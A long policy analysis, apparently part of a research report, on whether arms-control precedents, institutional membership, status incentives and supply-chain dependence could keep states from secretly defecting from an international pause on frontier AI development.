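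Governments may also want such agreements for reasons that have little to do with ending a race. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. It finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. A government that seeks advantage will try to limit the weapons its rival builds best while staying free to compete in others.

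The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 was much deeper. It cut missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by about 40%, and it allowed inspectors onto military sites. It had no formal penalties, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim that deep agreements need enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. The collapsing Soviet economy might have forced cuts anyway.

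That answer is reasonable, but it would be hard to disprove. START also gave each side evidence that the other was making its cuts, and Russia completed them in 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, argues that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible. The timing of Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 seems to fit. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* reports that the series of treaties ended in February 2026, when New START expired after President Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep to its limits for another year.

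The most important known breach of the missile defence treaty was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. American satellites found this one far inland in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it was a violation. A building of that size is hard to hide, and turning one radar into a working national defence would have taken years, so the United States could safely wait.

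Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Selection accounts for some of this success, because some members had already decided to disarm. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their weapons. The convention added inspections and a common obligation, and it brought in countries that might otherwise have kept their stocks.

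Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also visit ordinary chemical plants, where companies can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. Any member can demand a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another member's country. No member has ever done so, even after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denied the accusation, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian officials. The convention has therefore been good at supervising the destruction of declared stocks but much less effective against hidden weapons.

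**The Montreal Protocol** is often called the most successful environmental agreement, but Downs and colleagues consider it shallow, citing economists who concluded that it mostly wrote down cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that countries were ready to make voluntarily. This argument fits the original 1987 treaty better than the later amendments, which required a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Members also had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Downs and colleagues used earlier work by the economist Scott Barrett to question the treaty's value. Gan cites Barrett for the view that environmental agreements work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country.

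Production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who used the banned chemical because it was cheaper. A second team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen close to their earlier level.

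The violators here were companies. No evidence showed that the Chinese government had ordered the production, and the government had little to gain from protecting it. Official reports did not show the problem for about five years. Foreign scientists discovered it only because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where they could measure it without permission to enter a factory.

### The cost of being inspected

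Better inspection might have exposed the Soviet biological programme sooner, but states seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection can be dangerous. An agreement needs enough transparency to convince each side that the other is complying, but the same access may reveal where a state keeps its weapons, how they work and where its defences are weak. A rival could use that information in an attack.

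According to this argument, arms control is possible only if each state can allow enough transparency to assure its rival without endangering itself. If either state cannot, both may prefer an agreement to an arms race and still fail to reach one.

Weak states often have the most to hide from rivals. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. An essay in War on the Rocks says the plan could have given Washington a great deal of valuable intelligence, because Soviet security depended on concealing the country's weakness. During the missile race of the 1950s, honest inspections would have calmed American fears, but they would also have revealed to the Pentagon how little the Soviet Union could do to retaliate against an attack.

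Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries. Iraq's fears had some basis. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Such cases show that the trade-off exists, but can't easily establish that it mattered more than other obstacles. A government that expects to win a race may reject inspections for that reason alone.

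Technology can help rivals count each other's weapons without becoming able to destroy them all. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite without looking inside them, and concrete protected the missiles even when the other side knew where they were. START counted the launch tubes on submarines but did not require navies to reveal where the submarines were at sea.

Verifying compliance is harder if civilian and military activity look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) emphasises how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect a violation, and if the technology is everywhere, that access exposes more secrets. Biological weapons have both problems, since the equipment that grows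 bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

Frontier AI seems to have both problems. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or plan military operations, and these uses may all look the same from outside. An inspector with enough access to tell them apart might learn how the best models work or how to steal them. Gan's model of an AI pause includes the money and effort that inspection takes, but not this security risk. Adding the risk would make agreement harder to reach in the model.

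### How AI compares

AI has some of the features that helped earlier agreements. Few companies can build frontier models, and even fewer can make the chips. Gan argues that cooperation is easier when the shared danger is large and the participants are few, and that a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from small numbers, because a handful of chemical companies made most CFCs. But small numbers don't guarantee success. The Washington naval treaty collapsed with only five members, and the United States and the Soviet Union had an arms race with only two participants.

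The danger also has to seem real to the governments involved. Finke thinks fear of nuclear war persuaded members of the NPT to accept inspections they would otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. If governments feared AI as much, they might tolerate more inspection, but so far they have not acted as though they have that fear.

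AI has no cheap substitute. Chemical companies could give up CFCs because they could sell other products for the same purposes, and even then some Chinese factories returned to CFC-11 to save money. A developer that stops improving its models has nothing comparable to offer customers who want the most capable system. Finke notes that AI could cause a catastrophe, as nuclear and biological weapons could, and that restricting it requires short-term economic sacrifice, as environmental rules do.

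In the more successful cases, members also gave up things they could do without. Generals doubted the value of chemical weapons, and after START both sides still had enough warheads to destroy each other. Governments that expect AI to decide economic and military power would give up much more by limiting it. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state may secretly break a ban if it values the technology and expects no inspections.

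Inspectors could count chips and large data centres, much as they once counted missiles, although chips are smaller and easier to move. This would help only partly, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same chips, while a missile's range and number of warheads change slowly. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, because better data and methods would keep improving models. Developers under such a cap would have a strong incentive to work harder on those methods, as the navies of the 1920s turned to cruisers when they could no longer build battleships.

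## Whether membership and status changed the powers brought into institutions

Proposals for a shared AI regime are often based on the idea that joining makes a rival more restrained. Western governments have acted on this idea at least three times since 1945, with West Germany, Russia and China. All three grew much stronger after joining, so their records show what members did once they had more power to resist.

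### Why a seat might restrain its holder

One explanation is strategic binding. *After victory* (Ikenberry, 2001) argues that countries that win major wars try to build stable relations with the others, and that the result depends on how well they can make commitments and restrain their own power. Weaker states fear that the victor will dominate or abandon them, but they have less reason to resist its lead if it gives them a say and accepts rules that limit it too. No state has to change its aims for this to work.

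Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions such as the WTO and NATO, the American-led military alliance, limit the most powerful state. The WTO's later history supports him. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear cases. A government that lost a dispute could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

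In *Social States* (2008), Johnston studied China's part in security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and asked why a state would cooperate when this did not serve its material power. He distinguished three processes by which institutions socialise a newcomer's officials. In mimicking, the newcomer copies the other members because it does not yet know how the institution works. In social influence, it seeks their approval and avoids their disapproval because both affect its standing. In persuasion, its officials adopt new beliefs about what works or what is right.

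The difference matters most for secret defection. Officials who believe in a rule have a reason to keep it even when nobody is watching. Social influence works only when others can see what a state does, so it gives the state a reason to hide breaches as well as to avoid them. Mimicking may change little more than procedure.

Even procedural work can affect a member government, though. China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980. According to Ambrosetti's 2010 review of Johnston's *Social States*, the work required a group of arms control experts in the Chinese foreign ministry. The group grew, competed with the armed forces and the nuclear weapons specialists, and developed its own interest in China's continued participation. Ambrosetti finds Johnston's evidence of persuasion weaker. That evidence comes from China's participation in a regional security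 forum run by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and relies partly on official speeches. Chinese leaders may simply have wanted a counterweight to American pressure.

A third explanation is status. In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) apply the psychological theory that groups want a positive identity of their own. A state that feels undervalued can pursue mobility by copying the leading states so that they will admit it. It can pursue competition by trying to equal or beat them, or creativity by seeking admiration for a different kind of achievement or presenting a supposed weakness as a strength. A seat in an institution rewards a state pursuing mobility much more than one pursuing competition.

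### What else changed

Membership was only one of several things that might have restrained the three countries.

| | West Germany | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign occupation | Until 1955 | None | None |
| Alliance with the other main members | Yes, with allied troops on its soil | No | No |
| Domestic politics | Stable democracy | Partial democracy, later reversed | Market reforms under one-party rule |
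| Military strength after entry | Rebuilt inside NATO | Very weak, then recovering | Growing quickly |
| Force against neighbours after entry | None | Georgia in 2008, Ukraine from 2014 | No war, but a deadly border clash with India and coercion at sea |

The country with the best record is also the one with the most other reasons for restraint.

### West Germany

In 1951 West Germany and five neighbours agreed to create the European Coal and Steel Community, which put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Armies depended on both materials. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, said the plan would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". In 1955 West Germany joined NATO, placed its new army largely under allied command, and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

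All three explanations fit what followed, so this case cannot show which is right. France accepted the same limits on its own industry, as binding requires. German officials worked every day with people from countries that Germany had recently invaded. West Germany also gained status, because the Community replaced an international authority in the Ruhr that had controlled only German industry.

Defeat and occupation explain much of the early restraint, since West Germany had no army until 1955. After that it depended on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union. The control of coal and steel probably mattered less than Schuman hoped. During a coal glut in 1959, member governments refused the High Authority the emergency powers it asked for.

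Membership did not end German interest in nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany held secret talks with France and Italy about developing them together, until Charles de Gaulle came to power and ended the project. American protection, and the fear of losing it, probably did more than the Community to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from after 1990. Germany reunified, the wartime allies gave up their remaining rights over it, Soviet troops left, and most American troops went home. If only outside force had been restraining Germany, its behaviour should have changed. But Germany stayed in NATO, repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accepted a limit of 370,000 troops. The limit was one of the conditions of reunification, but Germany later cut its forces far below it.

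Germany also changed as a society, so nobody can say how much of its restraint came from institutions and how much from 40 years of democracy. Deudney and Ikenberry attribute the Western order to a combination of security "co-binding", American leadership that allies could influence, capitalism, and a shared civic identity. An AI institution that included both Washington and Beijing would have to work without most of these.

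### Russia

Russia joined the Council of Europe, an organisation for democracy and human rights, in 1996. In 1998 it joined the G7, a group of leading rich democracies, which became the G8, and in 2002 it gained a regular forum with NATO, the NATO-Russia Council. It sent troops into Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Some of Russia's conduct changed after it joined the Council of Europe. It had promised on entry to abolish the death penalty. It never formally did so, but it stopped executions in 1996 and kept the moratorium after its expulsion in 2022. The effect of membership is hard to find on matters that Russian leaders considered vital. Russia joined during a war in Chechnya, a region trying to break away, and began another war there three years later.

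*Prestige Matters* (2010), a Belfer Center policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, puts much of the blame on how the West treated Russia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vladimir Putin shared intelligence with the United States, opened Russian airspace to American planes and accepted American bases in Central Asia. He closed a listening post in Cuba and a naval base in Vietnam, and he reacted calmly when the Baltic states joined NATO.

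The Bush administration did not treat Putin as an equal in return. It kept a Cold War restriction on Russian trade, invaded Iraq without consulting Moscow and supported popular uprisings in countries next to Russia. Larson and Shevchenko see Russia's attack on Georgia partly as a demand for recognition. They credit President Obama's more respectful approach with securing Russian help on Iran's nuclear programme and supply flights to Afghanistan.

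The brief is right that membership can give a country less status than it appears to. The NATO-Russia Council gave Moscow no veto over NATO's decisions, and the finance ministers of the original seven continued to meet without Russia. But the brief's explanation is hard to disprove, because any aggression can count as evidence that earlier respect was insufficient. Russia took Crimea four years after the brief appeared, while still a G8 member. The other members suspended Russia within weeks, but it kept Crimea.

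Military weakness is a simpler explanation for Russia's early restraint. Its army struggled in Chechnya in the 1990s, and closing distant bases saved money. By 2008, years of high oil prices had paid for a recovery. A state too weak to attack its neighbours does not need an institution to restrain it, and its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do later.

Russia's fear of decline may also have mattered. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that a state's willingness to take risks for status depends on whether its power is rising or falling, and uses this to explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China. If that also holds for AI, equal membership in an institution may do little to reassure a government that thinks it is losing its lead.

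### China and the WTO

China joined the WTO in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiation. The Chinese government says it reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and regulations to meet the terms. Average tariffs fell from about 15% in 2001 to just under 10% by 2010. Johnston (2019) points out in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* that tariffs had fallen a long way since the United States adopted its policy of engagement in the 1990s, and that the largest drop came after entry.

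Selection explains part of this, because reformers in Beijing already wanted to expose state companies to competition. They used the WTO's demands against opponents at home. The agreement may still have constrained China as a whole by helping the reformers win a domestic argument they might otherwise have lost. Like the arms control experts in the foreign ministry, they supported the institution from inside the government.

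China has complied with WTO rulings more than its reputation suggests, usually changing the specific measure that judges ruled against, though often slowly. In March 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. The final ruling came in August 2014, and China abolished the export quotas in January 2015. WTO rulings do not require governments to compensate others for past harm, so China kept the benefits of nearly three years of restrictions after the complaint. Such a delay may be tolerable in a trade dispute, but it is more than three times the American lead in AI.

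Formal compliance can also leave a market closed. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against China's restrictions on foreign payment card companies. China changed its rules, but American Express did not get a licence to process payments in Chinese currency until 2020.

**Subsidies** have caused longer disputes, partly because the rules are unclear. Members must report their subsidies to the WTO, but China did not report its local governments' subsidies until 2016, 15 years after it joined. Other governments also complain that Chinese state companies sell materials cheaply to favoured manufacturers. In 2011 WTO appeal judges ruled that state ownership alone does not make a company a "public body", which made it harder to treat state companies' low prices as subsidies. A government can follow such rules fairly closely and still do much of what its rivals thought it had given up.

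Forced technology transfer is even harder to police. When China joined the World Trade Organization, it promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in exchange for permission to invest. Companies later said that officials and Chinese business partners pressured them to do so in private, leaving little written evidence.

The United States brought a WTO case in 2018 against some of China's written licensing rules. China changed several of them the following year and passed a law that forbids officials to force companies to transfer technology. But the United States had meanwhile imposed tariffs over the same practices, and the WTO panel never ruled, so the case accounts for at most part of these changes.

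Johnston acknowledges that China still has barriers that break WTO rules, including weak protection of intellectual property, technology theft and secretive regulation. He cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development showing that between 2014 and 2018, China's barriers to trade in services fell in eight of 22 sectors and rose in ten, though most increases were small and the overall average fell slightly. He describes China as "moderately supportive" of the trade order.

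### China and the nuclear test ban

China also changed its position on arms control. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe how it began signing treaties in 1992 that it had attacked for years, including the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It also created legal controls on exports of sensitive materials and equipment. Bargains with Washington account for some of these changes. In 1997, for example, China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and the United States then allowed American companies to sell it nuclear technology.

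The test ban is Johnston's most useful case because complying required a real sacrifice from China. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve an American advantage in test data. The Chinese armed forces also wanted to finish their weapons programme.

*Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson 2013) recounts that China tested nuclear weapons once or twice a year during the test ban treaty negotiations from 1994 to 1996, when most other nuclear powers had stopped. Non-Western as well as Western countries criticized the tests. According to Ambrosetti's review, Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would avoid condemnation and protect their country's image as a "responsible" great power. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still notes that China was the second country to sign the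 treaty, after the United States. Johnston concludes that social influence, rather than threats or rewards, explains China's decision to sign.

Johnston's evidence comes largely from more than 120 interviews with officials and others involved. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that the interviews were anonymous, took place between 1996 and 2001, and concerned a very secretive part of government. Diplomats also have an incentive to describe a decision as responsible even if their leaders made it for other reasons. Ambrosetti objects that Johnston separates reputation from material power too neatly. A government with a poor reputation can lose money and influence, and criticism may carry more weight when it comes from powerful countries.

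Other explanations were circulating at the time. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, mentions Japan's moves to suspend part of its aid to China. Its author suspected that China had foreseen a technical breakthrough that would make further tests unnecessary. This is unproven, but the timing is suggestive, since China carried out its last acknowledged test in July 1996, less than two months before it signed the test ban treaty. Like the countries that stopped restricting payments before they signed the IMF rule, China may have joined when it was ready to comply.

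That explains why China signed the treaty better than it explains why China has not resumed testing in the decades since. China is now expanding its arsenal quickly, and full-scale tests would help it develop new warheads, but as far as anyone outside China can show, it has not carried one out since 1996. The treaty has probably constrained it, although the restraint of other nuclear powers, also partly a result of the treaty, gave it another reason not to resume.

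In February 2026 the United States for the first time directly accused China of breaking the nuclear test ban. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a senior American official alleged a test on 22 June 2020 and preparations for others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. The official claimed that China had exploded the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the accusation groundless. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that Washington has also raised its suspicions in confidential talks with Beijing.

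The available measurements do not settle the matter. The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the ban, recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on that day but could not determine their cause. Its network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The treaty provides for stronger checks, but members cannot use them until nine more countries ratify it, including China and the United States.

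If the allegation is true, China hid the test to avoid disapproval, which fits social influence much better than persuasion. Even then, the ban would have limited what China could do. Liang cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies, which found that explosions under 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety tests and for developing simple, low-yield weapons.

### Two readings of engagement with China

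Many American officials and scholars think that engagement with China failed. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) says the policy assumed that contact with the United States would make China more liberal and that shared long-term interests would lead to cooperation. The 2017 National Security Strategy said the approach had failed. According to The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, the scholar Aaron Friedberg argues that Washington underestimated the "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" of the Chinese Communist Party. Critics also think that because of engagement, the United States lost some 20 years it could have spent preparing to compete.

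Johnston replies that the officials behind the policy promised less than its critics claim. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said that progress on human rights in China would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". That year President Clinton listed six areas in which engagement should draw China into international rules: security partnerships, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston judges that by 2019 China supported existing rules more than before in all of these areas except human rights.

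That comparison shows what happened after engagement began, but it doesn't show that engagement caused it. China had its own reasons to fight terrorism and limit pollution. Johnston also suggests that an isolated China might have built up its forces faster and helped Iran and North Korea acquire nuclear weapons. The critics imagine instead that the United States had used those years to contain a weaker China, and nobody can test either scenario.

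Institutions seem to have constrained specific Chinese conduct without changing China's main aims. China changed most where a rule was precise and others could see a breach, as with tariffs, export quotas and large nuclear explosions. It changed least where its leaders thought something vital was at stake, such as Communist Party rule, state support for industry and its claims in the South China Sea. A cap on AI training runs could be as precise as a tariff, but Chinese leaders may consider AI just as vital as those interests.

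Membership also made China a stronger rival. Its economy is more than ten times as large in dollar terms as it was in 2001, and access to foreign markets contributed to that growth. An AI institution that shared technology in return for good behaviour could likewise strengthen a member that later left.

### Status as a reason to race

Being ahead in AI is itself a source of status, and the American and Chinese governments have both made it an official goal. The American AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, calls for global technological dominance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports President Trump as saying that the main thing that matters in the race is beating China. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance emphasises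 a different kind of status, the equal right of all countries to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back.

The statements make it embarrassing for either government to accept second place, but they do not show how much status matters in its decisions. Governments choose such words partly for voters, investors and foreign audiences, and these two also have military and economic reasons to want the best AI.

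A seat in an institution can give a country recognition without its having to win the AI race. *Prestige Matters* recommends high-level dialogues and summits because they mark the participants as equals, and the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September gives China some of this recognition. Small courtesies can also help. When President Trump adopted the name "super intelligence", the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. But neither the dialogue nor the courtesy required either country to slow its AI development.

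Extending Gan's two-country game gives a rough estimate of how large a reward would have to be to make restraint the better choice. Suppose an institution gives its members prestige worth *r*, which, like the game's other benefits, they enjoy only if they avoid a catastrophe. If a country that breaks out loses this prestige, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 + 0.9*r* and breakout is still worth 3.2. Restraint is then the better choice once *r* reaches about 0.8, a fifth of the value of strategic control.

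If a violator instead keeps its seat, perhaps because nobody detects the breach, breakout is worth 3.2 + 0.8*r*. Restraint becomes the better choice only if *r* reaches 7, which is more than the value of strategic control (4). Recognition that comes with membership alone therefore gives almost no reason to keep the rules. If being the sole leader also brings prestige, the reward for restraint has to be larger whether or not a violator keeps its seat.

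Attaching conditions to status can cause resentment. In the 1990s the Clinton administration made entry to the WTO, NATO and the G7 depend on progress towards democracy and free markets. Larson and Shevchenko think this frustrated China and Russia, which had already made reforms, and pushed both to compete with the United States for prestige. An AI institution might avoid some of this resentment if its conditions concerned conduct in AI and applied equally to the United States.

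What earns countries status can also change. Freedman (2025) argues in *Can Status Competition Save the World?* that countries may begin to compete for prestige through green energy and lower emissions. The test ban suggests that countries can also earn prestige by refraining from an activity, at least when most other countries condemn it.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows how that pressure can fail. China, the United States and Russia all refused to sign it. Ambrosetti's review links the weak pressure to campaign groups driving the negotiations outside the usual forums. China may also have found it easier to refuse because the United States and Russia did too. Criticism of AI racing would have the same problem if Beijing and Washington could each defend their own racing by pointing to the other's.

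China could also seek status in AI without being first. It could lead new institutions, such as the world AI organisation it has proposed, or supply free models to poorer countries. Larson and Shevchenko would call this creativity instead of competition, but it would not require Chinese companies to slow down.

Freedman's example has a similar limit, because a country can display solar farms and electric cars but has little to show for pausing AI development. Prestige may therefore work better as a reward for visible safety achievements, such as being the first to demonstrate that a powerful system stays under human control.

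## Whether economic dependence restrains defection

Economic dependence could give a regime's members a stronger reason to comply than prestige does. A country whose AI industry relies on foreign chips, machines and customers could lose all of them by breaking an agreement. But the same dependence gives its government a reason to build its own supply chain before anyone can cut it off.

Gan's two-country game can show how these two effects interact. Suppose that access to a common market in AI technology is worth *T* to each country if it survives, and that a violator loses this access if the others detect the breach, which happens with probability *q*. Extending the earlier numbers, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 + 0.9*T* and breakout is worth 3.2 + 0.8(1 − *q*)*T*. Restraint is therefore the better choice if

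*T* × (0.1 + 0.8*q*) ≥ 0.7.

At a 50% chance of detection, *T* has to be at least 1.4, about a third of the value of strategic control. If *T* starts at 2 and falls by a fifth each year as the country replaces its imports, it is 1.6 after one year and 1.28 after two. By then the threat is too small to hold the agreement together.

### Trade and war

Most research on whether economic dependence restrains countries concerns war, which is a much more drastic step than a secret training run. John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) and their later work made the best-known statistical case that trade reduces conflict. They examined pairs of countries year by year from 1950 to 1985 and recorded whether each pair had a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. They measured dependence by dividing the trade between the two countries by each country's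 national income and using the smaller result, because the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. Pairs that depended more on each other's trade had fewer disputes, even after allowing for democracy, alliances, shared borders and relative power.

Whether trade appears to reduce conflict depends on the method. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied 1870 to 1938, measured dependence by each partner's share of a country's total trade, and found that closely linked pairs of countries had more disputes. Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker (1998) reanalysed Oneal and Russett's data and found that the effect of trade disappeared when they controlled for how long each pair had been at peace.

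Causation may also run from conflict to trade, since companies trade less with countries they expect their own to fight. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade does reduce conflict once the model properly accounts for countries' size and the distance between them. Trade probably reduces the average risk of conflict somewhat, but an average over many pairs of countries is weak evidence about two great powers. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

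Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than the trade they have now. If a country gains 10 from trade, would lose 15 if cut off, and expects trade to continue with probability *p*, then the expected value of depending on trade is 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 this is 7.5, and the country has good reason to keep the peace. Below *p* = 0.6 it is negative, and the country may prefer to seize what it needs or do without. Copeland later applied the theory to Japan, which bought about 80% of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

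If Copeland is right, a regime that relies on economic threats has to make continued access look almost certain for members who keep the rules. Otherwise the threat makes every member less confident of keeping access and pushes members towards self-sufficiency.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why only some countries can make such threats. Global networks tend to develop a few hubs that everyone has to use. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or deny a rival access. Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012. In their account, leverage comes from controlling a hub that others cannot quickly replace, so a country can trade a great deal and still have little leverage.

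McFaul says in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China's dependence on the world economy makes invading Taiwan more costly but does not guarantee peace.

### Hubs in the AI supply chain

Several steps in making and using AI chips have only a few suppliers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments able to withhold it | Ways around a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss mirrors (Germany) | Netherlands, Germany, United States | Older machines, Chinese prototypes |
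| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, United States | Less advanced Chinese factories |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea, United States | Chinese memory makers, stockpiles |
| Accelerators, the processors that do AI calculations | Nvidia (United States) | United States | Huawei chips, smuggling |
| Rare earths, gallium and related materials | Chinese mines and refineries | China | New refineries, stockpiles |
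| Cloud access to chips | Data centres in many countries | United States, host countries | Shell companies, data centres at home |

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that moving one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that the mirrors come from one German company. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell these machines to China. According to press reports in December 2025, Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips.

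China's strongest position is in raw materials. It mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and refines 91% (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). Rare earths go into powerful magnets, including those in lithography machines. China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to US government estimates reported in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026).

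The steps also differ in how quickly a cut-off would be felt. A country would fall behind over several years without new lithography machines and over months without new chips, though it could keep using the chips already in its data centres. A government could end access to rented computing power or a hosted model within hours. A member planning a quick breakout therefore has little to fear from losing lithography machines, but much more if its training run depends on rented chips in another country.

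### American chip controls and Chinese minerals

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes two years of further restrictions intended to cut Chinese companies off from these chips and hold back China's own chip industry. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned that chip too.

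China restricted exports of certain rare earths the same month, after Washington had raised tariffs sharply. Some foreign car factories soon stopped production because they lacked rare-earth magnets. In July the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal on magnets. In October China announced far wider controls, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover some chips made abroad with American technology.

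Both sides then retreated after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year. It also suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for chip controls. Washington suspended a new rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Straits Times credits China's control of minerals with helping to make Washington back down. In this case dependence did restrain a government's use of export controls, but neither side offered to slow its AI development.

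In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that such sales earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Opponents say the chips help a rival catch up. Beijing seems wary of relying on American chips, since Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale.

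**The cloud rule.** Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) changed this in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. This is far below the hundreds of thousands of chips that Mint thinks a model well beyond today's frontier would take.

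The rule also applies to chips already in a data centre. An operator that later starts renting them to a restricted company needs a new authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

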